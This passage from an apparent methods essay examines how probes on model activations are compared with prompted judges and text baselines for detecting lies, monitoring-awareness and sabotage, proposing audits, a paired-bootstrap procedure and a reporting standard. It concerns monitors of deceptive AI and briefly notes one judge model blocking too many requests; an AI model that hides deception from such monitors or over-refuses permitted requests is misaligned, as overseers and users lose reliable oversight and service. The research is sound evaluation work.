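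The opposing essay argues that such a demonstration is harder than it looks. It raises the problems with labels, prompts and specially trained models described in the previous section, and adds that solving them may require the understanding of the model's internals that probes were supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers would also need probe scores from comparable honest models to decide what counts as a high score.

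These objections mean that nobody can yet be confident that probes work, though they don't show that probes fail. The available evidence offers probes little support. Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models with trained-in hidden beliefs, which are among the closest existing substitutes for a model that hides what it knows, and the better probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.65. Running a probe beside a judge is still reasonable when the probe takes a few percent of a server's capacity and its alarms go to a reviewer. Replacing the judge with a probe would require a test in which the judge fails and the probe succeeds, with labels that don't depend on either.

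## How common inflated gains are, and why they persist

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers on activation-based detectors rely on weak baselines. The evidence of inflated gains comes from individual cases, most of which people checked because the result looked doubtful. Systematic counts in neighbouring fields found weak baselines in most of the work examined, so the problem is probably common in detection research too, but the percentages from those fields can't be applied to it.

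### Cases without a census

*Probing is not enough*, a 2026 blog post, trained a probe to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it, and got an AUROC of 1.00. In the prompts, a tag identifying the user as a free-tier customer marked the monitored condition. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. A text search for the tag would have worked as well as the probe. The post also tested a direction for refusal, using harmful and harmless prompts that contained the same alarming words. The probe reached 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics, so most of the gain was real.

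Cases like these show how gains become inflated, but not how often. The author ran the extra checks because a perfect score looked suspicious, and researchers who rerun a baseline and find nothing wrong have little to report. The author also reviewed recent papers by hand, but checked for causal tests rather than baselines, and warns that the sample is small and not exhaustive.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, come closest to a count in interpretability, and they too examine causal claims. None of the ten papers they chose had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed a discussion in the body of a paper.

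There are only impressions, not counts, of how often interpretability papers use rigorous baselines. The team that tested SAE probes on 113 datasets wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that relatively few works had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines and continuous collaborative reviewing, which could eventually produce the records needed for a count.

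### Censuses in other fields

The longest record comes from document retrieval, the technology behind search engines. Since the 1990s, research groups have run their systems on the same documents and queries in an annual evaluation called TREC. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the results that later papers reported on TREC data at two conferences, SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008). Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but a significance test can only rule out luck, not a poor choice of baseline. Armstrong and colleagues found that the baselines were often worse than the median system originally submitted to TREC, and that only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system submitted. Their companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, reports no overall gain in effectiveness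 over the decade.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reran published experiments on recommender systems. They searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that used deep learning to recommend a short list of items, found 18, and could reproduce seven. They ran the neural methods with the settings each paper had reported as best, and tried 35 settings for each simple baseline, such as recommending what similar users had liked.

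Six of the seven neural methods did not consistently beat the simple ones. In one test, the neural method placed an item the user had actually chosen among its top five recommendations for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%. The original paper omitted that baseline and didn't explain how the others were tuned. The seventh method clearly beat the simple baselines, but its lead over a well-tuned linear model was small and disappeared on some measures.

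Six of the seven reproducible papers is 86%, but the 11 that could not be reproduced may differ. Across all 18 papers, the share would be 33% if all 11 had sound results and 94% if none did. A larger follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

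The most complete count of weak baselines comes from research on neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. These networks are meant to be faster than standard numerical solvers, which serve as the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that compared the two, and found 82. Of the 76 that claimed to beat the standard solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning they broke at least one of two rules. The first rule is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. The second is to use an efficient solver for the equation in question. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so 79% may be too low.

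They also reran ten of the papers' comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard solver beat the neural network. In another, a thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold. But they mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% doesn't mean that four in five of the claims were false, since a method tested against a weak baseline might still beat a strong one.

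The fourth example is the closest to detection. Membership-inference attacks are methods for determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks that use only dates, words or short phrases in the text, and not the model. These beat the best reported attack on all eight published datasets they studied. On WikiMIA, which takes its training texts from before 2017 and its other texts from after 2023, the best earlier attack identified 43.2% of training texts at a 5% false positive rate. A rule based on dates identified 52.3%, and a word-count classifier identified 94.7%.

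On three of the eight datasets, the blind attacks led by less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, the word classifier led by an AUROC of 0.914 to 0.880, but it fell to 0.803 when Das and colleagues split the data so that no author had books in both the training and test sets. But a blind attack should do no better than guessing if the two groups of texts differ only in membership, so even a near tie shows that the dataset can't be used to establish whether an attack extracts anything from the model.

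### What carries over to detection papers

These mistakes have close counterparts in detection research. Comparing solvers at different accuracies is like comparing detection rates at different false positive rates. Using a slow solver as the baseline is like using an outdated judge, and leaving recommenders untuned is like giving a probe or judge only one try. Like the creators of membership datasets, detection researchers often take positive and negative examples from different sources, which is how word counts came close to perfect scores on harmful prompts.

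A probe that does no better than a word-count classifier can still be a useful monitor, because wording is a legitimate clue to whether a request is harmful. The same result means something different in membership inference, where a text's wording shouldn't reveal whether the text was in the training data.

These rates from other fields are a poor guide to detection papers. They measure different things: broken rules in fluid dynamics, losses to simple methods in recommender systems, and flawed datasets in membership inference. The researchers also chose fields where they already suspected a problem. Detection papers make several kinds of claims, and omitting a judge is a fault in only some of them.

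### Eight papers from 2025 and 2026

A sample of eight papers shows what a count for detection papers might record. All eight train classifiers on activations, and they came from recommendations and from preprint searches for work on probe baselines in December 2026. The selection followed no preset rule, so the sample is only illustrative. Searching for "baseline" probably also favours papers with careful baselines.

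Seven of the eight papers have appeared above. The other is *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which compares its probes for detecting harmful prompts with three commercial models and ready-made filters. The probes did better, but the paper calls these experiments preliminary. In the table, a dash means that the item was not found, though the paper may still include it.

| Paper | Text baseline | Prompted judge | Rival fine-tuned on the same data | Stated tuning of rivals | Matched false positives |
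|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best of four prompts on development data | Yes |
| *Beyond Linear Probes* | – | Yes | – | One prompt | – |
| Lee and Kondor | – | – | – | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Average of three prompts | – |
| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | – | – | Yes | Same settings as the new method | Yes |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – |
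| Laubrock | Yes | Yes | – | Several prompts | – |
| Spanioli and David | – | – | – | Chosen on validation data | – |

Only McKenzie and colleagues' paper has an entry in every column. Three papers include a text baseline, four include a prompted judge, and two include a competing model fine-tuned on the same data. Many of the missing entries are harmless because papers such as Lee and Kondor's don't claim to beat methods that work from text. Missing entries matter more in papers that make that claim, such as Xu and colleagues'.

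A reported gain over baselines can also be weaker evidence than it seems. At a 1% false positive rate, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's new method caught 38.7% of invented tool arguments, compared with 28.3% for a fine-tuned judge and 3.8% for a linear probe. But their test set had only about 197 calls without invented arguments, so these figures are very uncertain.

We could learn very little about the field from eight papers, even if they had been drawn at random. Two out of eight is 25%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 3% to 65%.

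### What a proper audit would take

An audit should start with a sampling frame, a list of every paper that could be chosen. A suitable frame would include all conference papers and preprints from 2025 and 2026 that evaluate a detector built on activations and claim in the abstract that it beats another method. The auditors would publish their search terms and draw 100 papers at random.

Two people would then code each paper independently, starting with the kind of claim it makes, since that determines which baseline it needs. They should read the appendices, because important baselines can appear there, as the judges do in *Beyond Linear Probes*.

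An audit of baselines needs concrete questions. In Lin and Liu's audit, the coders agreed on the type of causal claim in 24 of 30 papers, but on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions in only 17. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.56 and 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counted as disclosure. Asking whether a baseline is strong would cause the same kind of disagreement, which should be much less common if coders are asked whether the baseline got the same training examples as the proposed method.

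If a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn papers has a weak baseline, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 papers, the margin of error is 10 percentage points either way for a share of 50%, and 8 points for a share of 79%. That is precise enough to tell a widespread problem from a rare one, but not to compare topics. If 30 of the papers were about deception, the margin for those alone would be up to 18 points.

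A larger sample doesn't correct coding mistakes. Suppose 80% of baselines are weak, and the coders miss a tenth of these and wrongly flag a tenth of the sound ones. They would report 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, however many papers they read.

Coding the papers also can't show how large the inflation is, so the auditors should rerun some of the comparisons. They should choose these at random and include papers whose baselines look sound, since poor tuning is hard to spot from the paper alone. If only 39% of papers are reproducible, as in the first recommender study, the auditors would need to attempt about 50 reruns to get 20 that succeed. If a better baseline erased the gain in 10 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from 27% to 73%. That is wide, but the reruns would also give a typical size for the inflation.

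### Why weak baselines persist

Researchers often copy baselines from earlier papers, which saves work but passes on any weaknesses in those baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several recommender papers used neural collaborative filtering as a state-of-the-art baseline. Simple methods beat it on one dataset and nearly matched it on another, so a new method could beat it without outperforming simple methods. Spanioli and David reused classifiers that Kantamneni and colleagues had released. These classifiers were strong baselines in the original study, but they were at a disadvantage against rules with access to every layer.

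Copying results from earlier papers can also help. The retrieval researcher Jimmy Lin (2018) described how language processing researchers repeat the results table from earlier papers and add a row of their own. Everyone can then see the strongest earlier result, and leaving it out would look odd. Retrieval researchers more often picked their own baselines. However, papers can only share a results table if they use the same data. The recommender papers used more than 20 public datasets, and most of these datasets appeared in only one or two papers.

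Another suggested cause is that authors know only one side of the comparison well. McGreivy and Hakim partly blame machine learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, and add that even specialists struggle to predict which solver will be fastest. This is their judgment as researchers in the field, and they didn't test it. The same explanation would fit interpretability researchers who write a one-line prompt for a judge, and sceptics who train a single weak probe. An audit could test it by recording whether any author had published on the rival method before.

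The price of strong judges is a weaker explanation, at least for short texts. In the study of judges that had to solve a task before marking it, twelve calls to the larger model cost about 15 pence. At that rate, judging 4,000 test texts costs £50, and trying nine prompts on 1,000 validation texts costs about £110. Most research groups could afford this. Long agent sessions cost far more, which may well push researchers towards small judges or a single prompt. Some strong judges also block too many requests to be usable, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in one comparison on sabotage.

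Judges also keep improving, so a fair comparison can become outdated between submission and publication. The choice of model can matter a lot. In Laubrock's pilot, four commercial models rated their confidence that an AI had written a chat message, using five versions of the prompt. The AUROC of these ratings was between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini and between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would beat GPT-5.4-mini by at least 0.46 but could lose to Claude Opus 4.6.

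We don't know how often a newer judge would overturn a published ranking. Publication delay doesn't explain every use of an old judge. *Beyond Linear Probes* appeared in September 2025, but two of its three judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were released in the first seven months of 2024.

### Unpublished null results

The best evidence on unreported failures again comes from fluid dynamics. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers with a random sample of 60 papers on a type of neural network that is known to be slower. Of the 76 papers, 80% mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract. Of the 60, 8% did so in the abstract and 12% did so anywhere in the paper. Unreported failures may not explain all of this difference, because researchers who never meant to build a fast solver have less reason to discuss speed. But the gap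 is very large, and in a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, none reported only negative results.

Selective publication can create apparent gains even when every comparison is fair. Suppose 100 teams each test a probe that is exactly as good as the judge it is compared with. The measured difference in AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, and a team writes a paper only if its probe leads by at least 0.02. About 16 teams would publish, with an average lead of 0.03. Readers would see 16 papers reporting that probes beat judges, but not the other 84 results.

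Negative results in interpretability can still be published and attract attention. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative result on SAE probes at ICML, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own disappointing results in a public post. *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous commentary, contrasts interpretability researchers, who declared their field in crisis over poor results, with post-training researchers, who got similar bad news and carried on. But these examples involve well-known groups and a very popular method. A failed probe from a less prominent group might interest nobody, and there is no record of how many such failures exist.

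### Changing the incentives

McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which reviewers assess and accept the plan of an experiment before anyone knows the result, so a null result doesn't hurt the paper's chances of publication. This format suits a planned comparison between a probe and a judge, but a judge named in the plan may be outdated by the time the experiment is finished, so the plan should allow for a newer one. McGreivy and Hakim also propose that reviewers reject papers for unfair comparisons rather than for failing to beat a baseline.

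Competitions address one-sided expertise more directly. In Cadenza Labs' lie-detection contest, the black-box track gave teams a reason to spend weeks on methods that might have been an afterthought in a paper about probes. Organisers can get the same benefit for probes by keeping a white-box track, where weak probes built by sceptics have to compete with good ones.

The history of retrieval suggests that a competition isn't enough to stop researchers from using weak baselines. TREC had strong, public results that every group could use, but many authors still compared their systems with something below the median. Exposing the problem didn't end it either. According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, Lin examined two new neural retrieval methods nearly ten years after Armstrong and colleagues' census and found that they did not significantly beat carefully tuned older ones. Strong entries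 from a lie-detection contest will improve later papers only if reviewers require comparisons with them.

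## A standard for running and reporting the comparison

Reviewers can insist on strong comparisons only if they and the authors agree on what a strong comparison includes. The standard proposed here has two levels. The first is a minimum for any paper that presents an activation-based method as a detector. The second applies only if the authors claim their method is better than the alternatives. Both levels also apply in reverse, so authors who claim that judges beat probes have to build their probes with the same care.

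### The minimum

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about information, performance, cost or technique. Each needs a different rival, so reviewers can't judge the baselines until they know the claim.
2. Include a surface-text baseline that gets all the text the model had processed by the time the probe reads its activations. Fitting one takes minutes, and it can expose faults in the data, such as a tag that reveals the label.
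3. Include a plain linear probe on the same activations, fitted with a standard logistic regression package. This shows whether a more elaborate technique adds anything. The standard package guards against poor training settings, which badly weakened the linear probes of Kramár and colleagues.
4. Include a current prompted judge. Publish its full prompt, exact model version, answer format, date of use and share of refused requests. A one-line prompt or a bare yes-or-no answer can make a good judge look weak, and readers can't spot this without the details.
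5. Use the same training, validation and test texts for every method. Otherwise one method may get easier cases, and the paired test described below is impossible.
6. List every variant tried on each side, including the failures, and say which data decided between them. The best of many tries is partly luck, so a reader who learns that the authors tried 960 probes and one prompt knows which score to doubt.

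A study that uses probes only to learn how a model represents something can leave out the judge, as long as its abstract contains no claim about detection.

### Claims of superiority

Authors who say that their detector is better should add the following:

| Addition | Reason |
|---|---|
| A text model fine-tuned on the same examples as the probe | The gain may come from the labels, not the activations |
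| Similar tuning effort for every method, until the scores level off | A rival whose score is still rising might overtake the probe |
| A test set unlike the data used for training and tuning | Methods that are nearly perfect on familiar data can fail on new data |
| Detection rates at matched false positive rates, with the number of harmless texts | Any detector catches more if it may raise more false alarms |
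| The full cost of each method, including the work of extracting activations | A developer has to weigh a small gain against its price |
| Judge plus probe against judge plus a second text detector | Adding almost any reasonable detector to a judge helps |

Researchers should also choose one main comparison before they look at the test results, naming the rival, the test set and the metric. If a paper makes ten independent comparisons between equally good methods, the chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals for the difference excludes zero is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

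A lead also has to be large enough to matter. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, points out that no two methods perform identically, so with enough data any difference becomes statistically significant, even that between scores of 20.00 and 20.01. Authors can therefore state in advance the smallest difference that would change a developer's choice.

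### The paired bootstrap step by step

A probe and a judge have scored the same test texts, and the probe's AUROC is slightly higher. The researchers want to know how much this difference might change with another sample of similar texts. The paired bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

1. Put each text's label, probe score and judge score in one row.
2. Draw rows at random until there are as many positive and as many negative examples as in the original test set. Return each row after drawing it, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
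3. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn rows and subtract the judge's from the probe's.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

The nine invented answers used earlier to explain the AUROC can illustrate a draw. Detectors A and B both scored 0.85 on them. Suppose the first draw contains lies 1, 1, 3 and 4 and honest answers 5, 6, 6, 8 and 9. The lie scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs with detector A and in 18 with detector B, so the difference is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. A second draw, with lies 1, 2, 2 and 3 and honest answers 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9, gives a difference of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. With only nine answers, the differences vary widely.

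Both methods must get the same rows in every draw. If a draw contains many easy texts, both AUROCs rise, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared increase. For this reason, *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses the same drawn patients for every method. If several texts come from the same prompt or session, the researcher should draw whole groups instead of single texts, because near-copies aren't independent evidence.

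Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) set the default to 2,000 draws in *pROC*, their software package for such comparisons. In their experience, 2,000 draws reliably estimate only the first significant digit of a result, while 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second. The larger number is worth using when AUROCs differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

DeLong's test also accounts for the pairing and needs no random draws, but it works only for the full AUROC. The bootstrap can also compare detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, if the researcher recomputes each method's threshold in every draw.

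### What the interval leaves out

It is a mistake to run a significance test on the draws as if they were new data. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compares a combined model with XGBoost. The combined model did better in 741 of 1,000 draws, and a Wilcoxon test on the 1,000 differences gave a p-value below 0.001. But the researchers could have made that p-value as small as they liked by taking more draws. The combined model did not do better in the other 259 draws, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.52, so the data don't show which model is better.

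The uncertainty estimate also depends on what the researcher resamples. Kazei repeated the analysis on 30 random subsamples with equal class sizes and reported the range of the probe's margins over text, but warned that this range is not a confidence interval. For two results on Llama 3.2 3B, the range was entirely above zero, but a bootstrap over individual questions was consistent with no margin.

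The paired bootstrap keeps both trained detectors fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. That variation can be considerable. *Why2Speak* repeated one kind of reinforcement learning with three seeds, and the results varied more between seeds than between the two reward schemes it compared. Kramár and colleagues drew from their 100 seeds instead of from the test texts. By that measure, their selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but beat the design found by automated search only 51% of the time.

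*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends using pairs of complete training runs to estimate how often one method beats the other. Logistic regression gives almost the same probe every time, so the test-set interval is usually enough when comparing a plain linear probe with a fixed judge. For attention probes and fine-tuned models, authors should train several versions and report the variation between them as well as the test-set interval.

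### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

Many papers print a separate interval for each method, and readers conclude that two methods are equally good if the intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this among the common misreadings of confidence intervals. In several informal polls, Nicholls showed scientists bar charts with error bars, and most said that two methods with overlapping bars were statistically equivalent, even in a case where the difference was significant.

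Two methods' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If each method's interval is ±1.0, the interval for the difference is ±√2, or about ±1.41, rather than ±2.0. Scores that differ by 1.7 are therefore significantly different, although their intervals overlap.

The second is that methods tested on the same texts don't have independent errors. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard errors of the two scores and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

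variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 r σ_A σ_B

When two methods' scores are highly correlated, the difference between them can be far more certain than either score. In an example from Nicholls, method A averages 5.0 over ten test cases and method B averages 4.0, each with an error bar of ±1.0. The error bars alone don't show a clear winner, but if A did better in all ten cases, that is strong evidence that A is better, because two equal methods would produce that result about once in a thousand times.

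The same effect appears when a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 and a judge with an AUROC of 0.92 are tested on 300 positive and 300 negative examples. A standard approximation gives separate intervals of about 0.91 to 0.95 for the probe and 0.90 to 0.94 for the judge, whatever the correlation between the two.

| Correlation of the errors | 95% interval for the difference of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
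| 0.6 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 to 0.017 |

In the last row, the probe is significantly better even though the separate intervals overlap almost completely. Readers can't work out the correlation from two separate intervals, so authors have to report the interval for the difference.

### An invented paper

Suppose a paper presents a plain linear probe for detecting lies, tested on 300 lies and 300 honest replies. This example and its numbers are invented. The first draft compares the probe with word counts and a stock judge. A reviewer asks for a better judge, and the authors spend as much time on the judge's prompt as they spent on the probe.

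| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.93 |
| Tuned judge | 0.92 |
| Stock judge | 0.85 |
| Word counts | 0.81 |

The paired 95% interval for the probe's lead over the tuned judge runs from −0.01 to 0.03.

The information claim is well supported. The lead of 0.12 over word counts is too large to be sampling error, even if the two methods' errors were uncorrelated. A better text classifier might still reduce the lead.

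The comparison doesn't support the claim that the probe performs better. Of its 0.08 lead over the stock judge, 0.07 came from the weakness of that baseline. The remaining 0.01 could easily be chance, and the judge might even be slightly better. With four times as many texts, the interval would be about half as wide, and a measured lead of 0.01 would still only just reach significance.

The abstract may contain this sentence:

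> A linear probe detected lies better than word counts did (AUROC 0.93 against 0.81), but its 0.01 lead over a tuned prompted judge was too small to show which is better (95% paired interval −0.01 to 0.03).

It may not contain this one:

> Our probe outperforms prompted language models at detecting deception (AUROC 0.93 against 0.85).

Both numbers in the second sentence are correct, but the sentence is misleading. It presents a win over one untuned judge as a win over prompted models in general, even though the authors had already found a judge that did about as well as the winning method.

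"Our probe matches a tuned judge" also goes too far, because an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two methods are equal. *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme* (2023) describes a contest in which the intervals for the winner's lead over two other teams included zero, and concludes only that equal performance can't be ruled out.

The authors can say that the probe does about as well only if they chose a margin in advance. If they had accepted a loss of up to 0.02 for a detector that uses much less compute, the lower end of −0.01 would meet that condition. They could then claim that the probe saves compute without losing more than the margin, if they also reported the compute used and checked that the probe still performs well at a strict false positive rate. That result would still be publishable. Under the 2026 reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning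 conference, improved efficiency is as valuable a contribution as a new method.

### What existing checklists ask

Several existing checklists cover parts of this standard. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for science based on machine learning, which 19 researchers from different fields agreed on. Researchers who follow it explain why their baselines are appropriate, how they selected and tuned the models they report, and how they calculated uncertainty.

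These items don't cover whether the baselines got as much tuning as the new method, or the same training examples. The checklist also leaves out research whose main aim is a better machine learning method, although Kapoor and colleagues say parts of it could be useful there. It therefore covers a detection paper that uses a probe's accuracy as evidence about what a model represents, but not one that offers the probe as a better monitor.

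NeurIPS 2026 rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. The 16 questions cover whether the abstract reflects the results, how the authors chose their settings, what the error bars measure, and whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments needed. None is about whether the baselines are strong. Baselines come up only in the guidance on sharing code, under which authors should provide scripts that reproduce the baseline results. NeurIPS does ask people who propose a competition whether their baselines are "available and credible", and it could ask authors the same question.

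Two other conferences ask more directly about tuning. On its 2026 form, IJCAI asks for the number and range of values tried for each setting and the rule for choosing among them. In its *Reproducibility Checklist*, AAAI also asks about the values tried, and whether the authors tested the significance of any improvement. But many authors wouldn't consider a judge's prompt or the choice of judge a "setting", so they could answer truthfully after trying hundreds of probes and only one prompt.

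Conferences could add one question to their existing forms: for each method in the main comparison, how many variants did the authors try, on which data, and with which training examples? A new form may not be necessary. The question is factual, so two reviewers should rarely disagree about the answer.

Some evidence suggests that such questions change behaviour. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data. The following year, a new checklist recommended sharing them, and the proportion rose to over 75%. Other changes that year may have contributed to the rise, and it is easier to check that code exists than that a judge was tested fairly.

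### Can small groups afford it?

The minimum takes little money or equipment. Kazei worked alone on a personal computer with 16 GB of memory. At the prices given earlier, most groups can afford to run a strong judge on a few thousand short texts. A fine-tuned baseline needs more equipment, but not a large cluster. The experiments in *Why2Speak*, which include fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters, ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

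A group that can't pay to have all of its long agent sessions judged can run every method on the same random sample of them. The paired interval will be wider, as it should be with less data. A group can also skip the second level by not claiming that its method is better.

### Judges that change or disappear

If a company updates or withdraws a proprietary model used as a judge, nobody can repeat the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues raise this as a general problem with proprietary models, which can change without adequate notice. Using an open-weight judge alongside the proprietary one gives later researchers a comparison they can rerun.

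Publishing the labels and every method's score for each test text helps even more. Another group can then run a newer judge on the same texts and compute a paired confidence interval for the difference between it and the original probe. They don't need the probe's activations, and they can do this even if the model has been withdrawn. If the texts are too dangerous to publish, the authors can offer to run new judges on them.

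The abstract should name the judge model and the month of the test, because a claim to beat prompted judges in general may become false when the next model comes out.

### Where the demands stop

A reviewer can always think of one more baseline, so authors should be expected to treat the baselines they chose with equal care, not to beat every possible one. A cutoff date would help, for example by limiting the judges to models available three months before submission. The exact period is arbitrary, but fixing one would spare authors from having to test models released while they were writing.

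A reviewer who asks for another baseline should give a reason to think it would win, such as a published result on a similar task. If the authors can't run it, they can narrow the claim to the baselines they tested. The reviewer should accept this unless the missing baseline is one that the minimum requires.

Early work often doesn't need a comparison. The first probe for a new property may be worth publishing even if a judge would do better, because later versions may improve. The NeurIPS guidelines don't require experiments in theory papers, and the conference has a category for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper. But authors in that category still have to support their claims. An early paper can therefore leave out the judge if it says so, but it can't then claim that probes work better than existing methods.

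Authors who introduce a dataset should still run the word-count baseline if they say that the activations hold something the text lacks. A fault in the data is easiest to fix before other groups have built on the dataset.
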